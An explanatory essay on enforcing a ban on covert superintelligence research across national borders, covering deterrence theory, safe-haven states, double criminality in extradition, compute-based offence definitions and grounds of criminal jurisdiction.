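# Enforcing bans on covert dangerous research across national borders: treaties, coalitions and extradition

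## Why borders weaken deterrence

Governments sometimes ban research because they judge its product too dangerous for anyone to have. Treaties already forbid states to develop biological and chemical weapons, and several proposals would do the same for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Such a ban can prompt private groups or states to run covert projects, which are organised, funded efforts to do the banned research in secret. Enforcement has to reach these projects wherever they operate, and their people, money and equipment may be spread across several countries.

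*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full model treaty banning artificial superintelligence (ASI). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt. The treaty would prohibit AI training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations), as well as research that brings ASI closer or makes the ban harder to verify. The paper's main argument for the ban is that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably follow human intentions, and that a failure could end in human extinction.

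The need for a ban is disputed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the risk, and that many put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Alternatives include licensing AI developers, pooling the work in one international project and spending on defences. A ban would also mean giving up useful technology, and governments could abuse the surveillance that comes with it. Separately, Scher and colleagues also say that enforcement could fail because of countries outside the agreement or secret state-backed projects inside it.

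### Punishment and denial

Deterrence makes an action less appealing so that fewer people choose it. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as prison for a researcher or sanctions on a government. Deterrence by denial makes the action unlikely to succeed, so that an attempt seems like wasted effort. For example, a group that expects never to obtain enough chips has less reason to begin, regardless of the criminal penalties.

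MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on whether rival powers could deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, lists seven conditions for a threat to work. Three are hard to meet across a border: the party making the threat must be able to observe violations, have the means to carry the threat out, and threaten harm that outweighs what the violator hopes to gain. The essay also reports a common view among deterrence theorists that denial is more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, but weak unless it makes failure nearly certain.

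When police arrest the staff of a covert project, they both stop the work and begin the punishment. A state that cannot make the arrest loses both effects.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as a choice under risk. A person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment in money terms, p for the probability of conviction and U for the value the person places on an outcome. The expected value of offending is then

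p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, breaks p down further. Certainty of punishment is a chain of conditional probabilities, each the chance of passing one stage of the justice system given that the case has passed the stages before it. For a covert project the chain looks like this:

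expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of usable evidence × chance of custody × chance of conviction × sentence.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has a 50% chance of detecting a covert project on its own soil. If it detects the project, it has an 80% chance of obtaining admissible evidence, then a 90% chance of getting the suspects into custody and an 80% chance of convicting them. The overall chance of conviction is 28.8%, so if the sentence is ten years, someone deciding whether to join faces an expected punishment of about 2.9 years in prison.

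Bans are harder to enforce when a project is in another country, because sovereignty means that each state alone may use official power on its own territory. A parliament can pass a law that covers conduct abroad, but its police cannot arrest a suspect, search a data centre or compel a witness in another country unless that country consents, either case by case or in advance by treaty. Detectives who could act on their own authority at home must therefore ask the other government for records, testimony or extradition (the formal surrender of a suspect for trial). That government may refuse the request, delay it or lack the means to carry it out.

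The table sets the domestic case beside the same project in another country. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | At home | Abroad | Home ÷ abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Usable evidence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Custody | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Conviction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All stages together | 0.288 | 0.024 | 12 |
| Expected part of a ten-year sentence | 2.9 years | about 3 months | 12 |

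Several stages contribute to the twelvefold drop, custody most of all. If the prosecuting state always obtained custody but changed nothing else, the expected penalty abroad would rise only to about 1.2 years. If it instead restored detection and evidence to their domestic levels and left custody at 0.2, the expected penalty would be about eight months. Because the probabilities at each stage are multiplied together, a low probability at one stage reduces the benefit of improving the others.

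The product is a simplification. Nagin points out that equal changes at different stages need not deter equally, partly because a person can lose friends, a job and standing through arrest alone, even without a trial.

### Why longer sentences cannot close the gap

Longer sentences cannot fully offset a large drop in the chance of punishment. If that chance falls to a twelfth, a ten-year sentence would have to become 120 years to keep the expected punishment the same, and nobody can serve that long. Even a life term that kept a researcher in prison for 45 years would amount to only about 1.1 expected years at the foreign odds, compared with 2.9 for a ten-year sentence at home.

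Lawmakers will still be tempted by harsher penalties. Becker observed that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often combined harsh penalties with a low chance of capture. He suggested that this was because police and courts cost money, while a harsher statute looks cheap. He also examined Jeremy Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment should be more severe. Becker found the rule sound if the probability of punishment is outside the lawmaker's control and only the penalty can change. A state whose suspects live abroad is roughly in this position, since another government largely decides whether they are arrested. If a lawmaker controls both, Becker's model implies that more harmful offences should carry both a higher probability of punishment and a higher penalty.

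The evidence that long sentences deter crime is weak. Nagin singles out five studies as convincing. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of comparable people with one such conviction. The effect was moderate, and the added imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent deterrent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult penalties apply found no convincing fall in offending. The strongest result came from an experiment in which the prospect of a short but nearly certain jail term led people to pay overdue fines.

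Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence adds little or no deterrence. A committee of the US National Academies likewise called the extra deterrence from lengthening long sentences "modest at best". The US National Institute of Justice writes in *Five Things About Deterrence* that even draconian punishment is ineffective when offenders think they are very unlikely to be caught.

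These findings come mostly from people at risk of committing street crime. AI researchers may respond differently because they plan further ahead and have more to lose. Becker's model partly supports this, since people who could earn more outside prison lose more income by being in it. That is a reason to expect the threat of a ten-year sentence to deter researchers well at home, but it doesn't make them any more likely to serve one after moving abroad.

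Harsher penalties can also make punishment less likely, so a 120-year sentence could deter less than a ten-year one. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are very high. A foreign government may also be reluctant to extradite its own citizen to face such a penalty.

### Three countries and three kinds of host state

Scher and colleagues describe a case in the notes to their draft's article on restricted research (Article VIII). A firm based in state A employs someone who lives in state B and runs chips in state C over the internet. The firm's directors, payroll and internal messages are in A, the researcher and their laptop are in B, and the chips and the data centre's logs of what ran on them are in C.

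If prosecutors in A hear of the work, they can question the directors. But they need logs from C to show what the chips were doing, and they need B to extradite the researcher for trial. Officials in B may notice only a resident who works from home for a foreign firm, and officials in C may see only a paying customer. Quite possibly, nobody in any of the three governments has enough information to recognise an offence.

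Paragraph 4 of the draft article addresses this by barring every party from funding, hosting, supervising or otherwise assisting prohibited research, so A must stop the company, B the researcher and C the hosting. This establishes who is responsible if all three have joined, but it doesn't give A's police the right to act in B or C.

The outcome then depends on the host states, where the project or some part of it operates. A host state may be *willing to help*. B then arrests the researcher, C preserves the logs, and the chances in the table return towards their domestic values. The main loss is time, and how much that matters is uncertain. Tyler (2024), reviewing research on how people perceive the risk of punishment, ranks speed second to certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious because, except for fines, even the theory is ambiguous about whether faster punishment deters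 more, since some people would rather get a punishment over with.

Other host states are *willing but unable*. The government would like to act but does not control the area, or has police whom the project can bribe or outgun. In a comment on MIRI's post about covert projects, a reader asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from pursuing ASI. Cartels have money, an interest in unusual weapons and a long record of surviving governments, and the reader expected a surprising number of researchers to defect to them once a ban had closed off legal work. The MIRI author agreed that the problem was not trivial, but replied that coalition countries would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people have the necessary skills, and that social pressure would hold most of them back. Nearly all of these obstacles work by denial or persuasion. The reply does not explain how anyone would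 arrest the cartel's researchers, which suggests that punishment is a weak deterrent in such places.

The remaining host states are *unwilling*, because they shelter the project or run it. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global*, from a small advocacy site, describes how "safe havens" could arise if a country that does not want to slow AI down welcomes displaced projects as an economic opportunity or a strategic advantage. In such a country the chance of custody falls close to zero, and so does the expected penalty. The stigma of arrest disappears too, since a researcher indicted in one country may be a respected employee in another. If the government runs the project, the extradition request goes to the project's sponsors. Other states can only put pressure on the government itself, through sanctions or by cutting off its supply of chips, or use force as a last resort.

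One government can belong to different groups for different purposes. C might hand over server logs readily and still refuse to surrender a citizen.

### When one haven is enough

For most crimes, imperfect enforcement is good enough. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, because beyond some point catching one more burglar costs more than the burglary. That reasoning assumes that each offence does limited harm. Supporters of an ASI ban think a single successful violation could cause the whole catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. In its post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI argues that one incautious project could nullify the restraint of every state that had joined.

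Suppose ten covert projects start, and enforcement has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A 90 percent success rate would be excellent against burglary, but here it leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one project gets through.

Organisers who can move freely can also take their projects to the country where the risk of punishment is lowest, so strict enforcement in most other countries does little to deter the average project. MIRI therefore worries about talent: few people can advance the most capable AI systems, so a handful who relocate could make a large difference to a programme in a country outside the ban. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without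 global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A haven offers only legal safety, and a project also needs chips. MIRI argues that a ban can survive partial membership because few firms make them. How long that argument holds depends on the research ban itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by about two-thirds each year. Five more years at that rate would cut it more than two-hundredfold, and a stock of chips that was too small to matter at the start could then be enough. Research in a haven can therefore undermine efforts to deny chips to projects everywhere else, even if the haven never builds ASI.

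The strength of this argument depends on how much damage one success would do. People who expect advanced AI to cause harm gradually, through many separate misuses, have less reason to fear a single haven and can judge enforcement much as Becker judged it for burglary.

### People who expect a prize, or a safe outcome

The calculation so far leaves out what the organiser expects to gain. Suppose an organiser would give up ten years of liberty in exchange for success, and puts the chance of success at 10 percent. The expected gain is then worth one year of liberty. On the invented figures above, the expected penalty is 2.9 years at home, which is enough to deter this person, but only about three months abroad, which is not. If the organiser instead valued success at a hundred years of liberty, the expected gain would be ten years and neither penalty would be enough. To deter this organiser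 without changing the penalty, enforcers would have to push the chance of success below 2.9 percent at home and below 0.24 percent abroad.

Michael Mazarr, in *Understanding Deterrence*, counts the aggressor's level of motivation among the essential conditions for deterrence to succeed, and ASI may motivate aggressors more than any earlier technology. MIRI notes that a state could believe that winning would bring permanent dominance and coming second would bring subjugation. A group that controlled a superintelligence might also expect to be beyond the reach of any court, in which case the threat of punishment would deter only those who expected to fail or to be caught before they finished. However, leaders are often averse to risk, and a high chance of losing a huge investment might stop them even where the expected value favours going ahead.

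*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more hopeful. It argues that no state would defect if it understood the danger, since ASI would kill the defector too. It concedes that a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try, and it relies on a coalition of major powers to intimidate such a leader. It also cites North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, and a ban on ASI would have to prevent building, not just use. The argument from shared understanding also doesn't apply to people who think the danger is exaggerated, and they are the most likely to start a covert project.

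Some people who defy a ban will mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of agents who all care only about the common good, any one of whom can launch an initiative that affects everybody. If each acts on private judgement, someone will launch it more often than is good for the group, because the decision falls in practice to whoever makes the most favourable estimate. With many people estimating, that estimate is likely to be too favourable. A researcher who sincerely believes that a particular design is safe and would cure diseases fits this description, and may be willing to go to prison for it.

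Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. It might restrain a conscientious scientist who is in doubt, but is much less likely to restrain one who has already moved to another country to get around the law.

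## Defining a crime that other states will recognise

Under a rule called double criminality, a court will usually send a suspect abroad for trial only if the conduct is also a crime in the court's own country. The rule protects people from foreign punishment for acts that are legal where they live, but it also makes one country's ban hard to enforce abroad until other countries pass matching laws.

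### Prison terms and matching conduct

States mostly negotiate extradition treaties in pairs. The UN General Assembly's *Model Treaty on Extradition* (1990) is a template for them, and its second article sets out the usual test. Both states must punish the conduct with imprisonment, with a maximum term of at least one or two years (negotiators choose which). The test uses the longest sentence the law allows, so an offence that would probably bring six months still qualifies if the statute allows two years.

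The two crimes need not have the same name or the same legal elements, because the court looks at everything the suspect did. If state A calls an offence "unlicensed AI training" and state B calls it "endangering public safety", B can still extradite as long as its own law would punish the same acts. In tax cases, the template also says that B cannot refuse merely because it does not levy the same kind of tax.

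Double criminality can block an extradition request even between close allies. The United States asked Britain to extradite Ian Norris, a former head of the British manufacturer Morgan Crucible, on a charge of fixing prices in the 1990s. Price-fixing was a crime in America then, but Britain did not make it one until 2003. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused extradition on that charge. It let the case continue on charges of obstructing the investigation, which was a crime in both countries. Britain surrendered Norris in 2010, and an American court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for conspiring to obstruct justice.

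Under the European arrest warrant, EU members have dropped the double criminality check for 32 categories of serious crime, provided the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison in the requesting state. A breach that carries only a civil fine normally cannot lead to extradition.

### What frontier AI laws punish

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, risk the penalty if they fail to publish safety documents, make false statements about catastrophic risk, fail to report serious incidents or ignore their own safety framework. Building a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. The maximum penalty for a single violation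 is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment reduced these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has chosen the same maximums as the amended New York act. New York also bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is a duty to register, so a company that registers and pays its share of the running costs can go ahead.

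Fines under the EU AI Act are much larger. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices such as social scoring, according to INNOQ's *Article 99*. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a ceiling of 3 percent for providers of general-purpose models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces a paragraph that leaves the detailed penalty rules for most other breaches to member states, so a national parliament might add prison terms. But the prohibitions apply to selling or using these systems, so a company can still build one internally, as a technology lawyer points out in the 2025 essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*.

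A developer who broke these rules and left the country might owe a fine but would not normally face extradition for the breach. To seek extradition, prosecutors would need to charge a different crime. People running a covert project may well have committed one, because hiding chips and staff often involves forging customs papers, fraud or lying to investigators. But people working openly in a permissive country need not do any of this.

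### Treaties that require matching crimes

Weapons treaties deal with this problem by requiring their members to pass the missing laws. Under Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. It must pass criminal laws against these activities and apply them to its citizens abroad. But the article sets no minimum sentence, so two parties could both comply and still fail the extradition test if one allowed only short prison terms.

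Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including states that would not have signed a treaty. Each must adopt "appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover people who attempt, assist or finance these acts. Each state decides what is appropriate, so definitions and penalties vary.

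For extradition, the Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 is the best model of the three. It defines the offences itself, for example possessing radioactive material with intent to cause death or serious injury, so national laws start from the same wording. Parties must punish these offences in proportion to their gravity. The convention also adds the offences automatically to every existing extradition treaty between its parties. Older treaties that list extraditable crimes by name would otherwise not cover a new crime. The Convention against Torture contains a similar clause, which the compilation *Extradition* reproduces.

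Governments have been slow to pass the laws they promised. In the early 2020s, about 25 years after the chemical convention took effect, roughly 120 of its 193 parties had laws covering all the measures its administering body considers basic, and more than 30 had laws covering none of them. More than 180 states have sent the Security Council's committee at least one report on Resolution 1540, but a state can report without having passed the required laws, and the committee does not certify that a state's laws are adequate. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has a little over 120 parties and no body that checks their legislation. If an AI ban followed the chemical convention's pace, some 70 potential host states would still have incomplete laws or none after 25 years.

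The MIRI draft agreement requires less than the nuclear convention. Its Article IX requires each party to impose penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter, but these need not include prison. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says only that prison sentences are plausible. A party that relied on heavy fines could comply and still be unable to extradite anyone. Negotiators could fix this by requiring a maximum prison sentence of, say, at least five years and copying the nuclear convention's extradition clause.

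Criminal penalties might do much to reduce dangerous research even without extradition. Scher estimates informally that making frontier AI research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, through stigma and lost investment as well as fear of punishment. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

### Cloning and embryo editing

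States can pass matching laws only if they agree on what to ban. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of cloned babies. Almost no government defended the practice, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for medical research as well. Britain and several other countries supported that research. In 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration calling for a ban on all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and said that its research policy would not change.

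National laws still differ. France punishes reproductive cloning with up to 30 years in prison, while the United States has no federal law against it. French prosecutors trying to extradite a suspect from the United States could therefore have trouble showing double criminality.

China had a similar gap when the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Chinese rules forbade the work, but no specific crime covered it. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. That charge might have failed against a licensed fertility doctor who did the same thing. China has since made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. AI researchers do not need a licence, so prosecutors could not bring a similar charge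 against them.

Companies can also look for a country whose law has a gap. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up working on embryo editing, had explored places that might allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Preventive says it first wants to establish whether the technique can be safe. If a host state permits the work, double criminality would normally protect the staff from extradition for it.

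The cloning dispute is a reason to agree on a narrow AI offence first. Many governments might accept prison terms for huge secret training runs but resist them for publishing an algorithm, and a treaty that required both could fail altogether. But a narrow offence would leave out much of the research that makes later projects cheaper.

### Banning superintelligence by name

Article II of the MIRI draft defines ASI as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Making it a crime to build such a system would cover every method, including ones not yet invented. But prosecutors would have to prove what the system could do, and no court could safely test it. A finished system might destroy humanity before anyone could be tried, so police would need to stop the project early, and the defence could then argue that the unfinished system was far from superintelligent.

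*What could a policy banning AGI look like*, an essay on banning artificial general intelligence, questions whether a vague definition is much of a problem. The lawyer's essay responds that courts can tolerate vagueness in ordinary crimes because a wrong verdict does limited harm, but this ban has to work before the harm occurs. Extradition is another reason for precision, because judges in both countries must find that the conduct is a crime.

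The lawyer recommends banning measurable precursors and cites figures from nuclear controls, such as 8 kg of plutonium and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is looser than the essay suggests because neither figure defines a crime. Inspectors use the plutonium figure as a benchmark, and the missile figure comes from a voluntary export-control arrangement.

For AI, the lawyer would prefer thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous replication or systematic deception, and regards limits on computing power as a blunt proxy. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. This is a serious problem for a criminal law, because people need to know in advance whether they would be breaking it. California's legislators had a similar concern, and SB 53 directs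 officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can work out before training whether the law applies to them.

### Counting operations and chips

The draft limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and forbids clusters outside monitored facilities from exceeding the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection or work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would exceed this limit by accident.

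The two limits reinforce each other. On the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so the time needed to reach the training limit is

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

A group that wants to train faster needs a larger cluster. If it assembles one in secret, it commits the chip offence before the training offence, which gives police a chance to act early.

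| What the law bans | What it catches | What it misses | Hardest thing to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building "superintelligence" | Any method that succeeds | Projects that police stop early | What the system could do |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Large runs, including harmless ones | Small experiments and, later, cheaper methods | The size of the run |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents at an unmonitored site | Hidden clusters, even before training | Smaller clusters | Who controlled the chips |
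| "Restricted research" | New methods at any scale | Work outside an uncertain boundary | That the work advances ASI |

Small experiments are important in algorithm research. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed less than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Larger tests are often necessary to show which ideas work at scale, so the limits would slow this research without making the first experiments illegal.

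The training limit also weakens over time. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately, but the change needs the governing council's approval to last beyond 30 days.

Criminal law cannot adapt so easily, because a court must apply the law in force when the suspect acted. If state A adopts a lower limit at once and state B takes a year, the same run can be a crime in A and legal in B during that year. Negotiators could borrow from the tax rule and agree that states may not refuse extradition because their thresholds differ. B's courts might still object to surrendering someone for a run that B allowed.

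### Why "restricted research" is harder

Article VIII of the draft tries to cover small experiments by restricting research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. This includes training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

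Each of these tests requires a prediction. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a medical-imaging model with half the usual computation. The work's legality depends on whether the method also helps general-purpose models, which the researcher may not know until someone tries it. Prosecutors would need expert witnesses to say how far the idea advanced the field, and the defence could probably find experts who disagreed. Scher discusses only how governments could verify compliance and leaves open where the boundary should lie.

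To handle dual use, chemical weapons law counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Purpose is a less helpful test for AI, because someone doing banned research and someone doing legal research may both want a model that learns more efficiently.

A list of named techniques would be clearer. The draft already includes a list of approved methods, but it applies only to training runs above 10^22 FLOP, about what 16 H100s can compute in a week. Below that level, a technical body could publish a list of prohibited experiments, and the crime would be to carry one out without permission. Such a list would always lag behind new ideas, and covert projects could learn from it which ideas look promising.

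Free-speech law could also prevent states from passing matching criminal laws. A US federal court held in 1996 that the constitution protects source code as speech. If American courts applied this to AI algorithms, Congress might be unable to criminalise publishing them, and the United States might then refuse to extradite people whom other countries wanted for publishing them.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

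The lawyer's essay argues for strict liability, which applies regardless of intent. Its examples are European data-protection fines, product liability and US export controls. The first two are not criminal, and American prosecutors must prove a wilful violation to send an exporter to prison. Strict liability would also complicate extradition, since some countries do not allow prison sentences without fault. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1985 that imprisoning someone for an absolute-liability offence violates the country's charter of rights.

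Requiring proof that the suspect meant to build ASI would make the offence too narrow, because many researchers would say, perhaps honestly, that they were building something safe or less powerful. Article II of the draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above its training limits aims at ASI. This is a sensible rule between governments, but in a criminal trial it would mean the prosecution did not have to prove the defendant's intent, and many courts would reject it as a breach of the presumption of innocence.

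A better definition of the offence would leave out ASI and require knowledge of the facts. The prosecution would have to prove that the suspect knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, that the run would exceed 10^24 FLOP or that the cluster was too large and undeclared. An honest counting error would be a defence, but a sincere belief that the model was safe would not. Lawmakers could add a lesser offence for carelessness.

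A crime that requires knowledge may not cover some automated research. Scher notes that AI companies are working to automate research, so someone might give a team of AI agents a broad goal and only later learn that they had run a prohibited experiment. The law could cover this by making it a crime to set agents to work on AI research while recklessly ignoring the risk that they would break the ban.

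### Attempts, money and help

A training offence that is complete only at 10^24 FLOP would often apply too late. On the assumptions above, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s lasts about 23 days and crosses the limit on day 12. If police arrive on day 10, nobody has yet completed the offence. The law therefore needs to punish attempts, and prosecutors can use the code, budget and chip orders to show how large a run the suspects had planned. SB 53 similarly defines a frontier developer by the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use".

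The draft's rule against assisting prohibited research extends to teaching and publishing. The rule is a duty on states, and copying it into a criminal code could expose a lecturer to prosecution if a former student later joins a covert project. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has a narrower test, under which people who contribute to a group's crime must either intend to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the offence. Applied to AI, this test would cover an investor who knows what the money is for, but not a landlord or electricity supplier who is unaware of the research.

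### The offence in three countries

Suppose the company in state A pays for this 23-day run, its employee in state B starts it remotely, and the chips sit in an undeclared data centre in state C. All three states have adopted the same offence, with a maximum sentence of five years. The company's directors in A are guilty of organising and financing the run. The employee in B is guilty of carrying it out, or of attempting to if police intervene before day 12. The data centre's owner in C is guilty of keeping an undeclared cluster, even if the owner believed the customer was designing drugs. Convicting the owner of assisting the run would require proof that the owner knew its purpose.

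If A asks B to extradite the researcher, the request passes the double criminality test. But it would fail if B punished illegal training only with fines, even though B has joined the treaty and may be complying with it. It may also fail if B has set its limit at 10^25 FLOP, since the run would then be legal there. A would then have to find another crime, such as lying to inspectors, which the researcher may not have committed.

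Now suppose the researcher uses only eight chips to test a more efficient training method. Neither measurable limit applies, so A's request depends entirely on the ban on restricted research. A court in B would have to decide whether that ban covers the method, and it could easily disagree with A.

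## Settling which states may prosecute

Even where the laws match, a state needs jurisdiction, meaning a legal basis for applying its own criminal law to the case. Several states may have jurisdiction over a project spread across several countries, but the states that most want to prosecute may have no jurisdiction if everything happens inside one haven.

### The Lotus judgment

The leading case on which states may prosecute arose from a collision on the high seas. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus hit the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt, killing eight Turks. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a court there sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France protested that only French courts could try him. The two governments put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the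 International Court of Justice, and in 1927 it ruled for Turkey.

The judgment separates the power to make law from the power to enforce it. A state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. But it has wide freedom to pass laws about conduct abroad and to try people under them in its own courts. Turkey could try Demons because he had landed in Turkey. If he had sailed straight home, Turkish law could still have covered what he did, but Turkish police could not have arrested him in France.

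The judges added that a state may treat an offence as committed on its territory if the effects occur there. The deaths happened aboard a Turkish ship, which for this purpose counted as Turkish territory. The rule against policing abroad still holds, but later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, and many international lawyers now think a state must show a real connection to the case.

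### Five grounds of jurisdiction

Lawyers usually recognise five such grounds. *Territory* covers crimes committed at least partly on a state's soil. *Nationality of the offender* lets a state punish its own citizens and companies wherever they act, and *nationality of the victim* lets it punish foreigners who harm its citizens abroad. The *protective* ground covers foreigners who threaten the state itself from abroad, for example by counterfeiting its currency. *Universal jurisdiction* lets a state try certain crimes no matter where they happened or who committed them.

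In the three-country example, a company in A employs a researcher in B who operates chips in C.

| Ground | Who could use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | A, B and C, because part of the offence took place in each | Other states have no claim unless harm reaches them |
| Offender's nationality | A over the company; any of the three over its own citizens | The researcher may be a citizen of some other state |
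| Victim's nationality | Any state whose citizens the project harms | If police act in time, there are no victims |
| Protective | Arguably any state | Governments disagree about whether ASI is a threat |
| Universal | Nobody yet | States would have to create it by treaty |

A, B and C all have good territorial claims, so jurisdiction is not the main obstacle in this case. Jurisdiction is harder to establish over a project that moves entirely to a haven and employs only the haven's citizens, because other states could then rely only on the protective ground or a treaty. If supporters of a ban are right, an ASI project threatens the survival of every state, which gives each one a stronger protective claim than counterfeiting does. But a government that considers the project safe would reject that reasoning. It might also object that a protective claim open to every state amounts to universal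 jurisdiction without the agreement that normally creates it.

### When several states want the same suspect

International law does not rank these claims. Governments often defer to the state where most of the crime took place, since the witnesses and evidence are usually there. In practice, the state that holds the suspect has the strongest position. The UN's model extradition treaty lets a state that receives competing requests choose between them. Prosecutors from EU states can meet at Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. Its non-binding guidelines list factors for them to weigh, such as the location of the suspects, the evidence and the victims.

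Suppose B arrests the researcher. A single trial in A might be best, because the directors and their messages are there, but B may prefer to try its own citizen. Many treaties bar extradition for conduct that a court has already judged, so B could protect the researcher with a quick trial and a token sentence. Each of the three states might instead leave an expensive, technical case to the others.

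The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for atrocities, takes a case only when the states with jurisdiction are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely, a principle called complementarity. Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests that drafters of an AI treaty could borrow this principle instead of designing a jurisdiction system from scratch. That would help against sham trials, but the treaty would need a body that other governments trusted to decide whether B's trial was genuine.

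### Piracy and the regional courts

Piracy is the oldest crime of universal jurisdiction, so any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try the crew. When attacks off Somalia surged in 2008, many governments had the legal power to prosecute the pirates their navies caught, but few wanted to. Trials at home were expensive, and some governments feared that the pirates would claim asylum afterwards. Jack Lang, a UN adviser, reported in January 2011 that patrolling states were releasing more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught.

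The solution was to hold the trials nearby. Countries in the region had few ships able to operate far out at sea, as a UN Office on Drugs and Crime brochure explains (UNODC, 2012), so foreign navies made the arrests and needed somewhere to take the suspects. Kenya, Tanzania, Mauritius and Seychelles were the first to offer to try them, according to UNODC's *Indian Ocean Division* page, and foreign donors helped to pay for the courts and prisons.

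Garowe Online's *Somalia* report describes how the Italian navy arrested six men after attacks on a container ship and a fishing vessel, then handed them to Seychelles under an agreement with the EU. The agreement allowed Seychelles to prosecute them, but whether it would do so depended on the evidence given to the attorney general.

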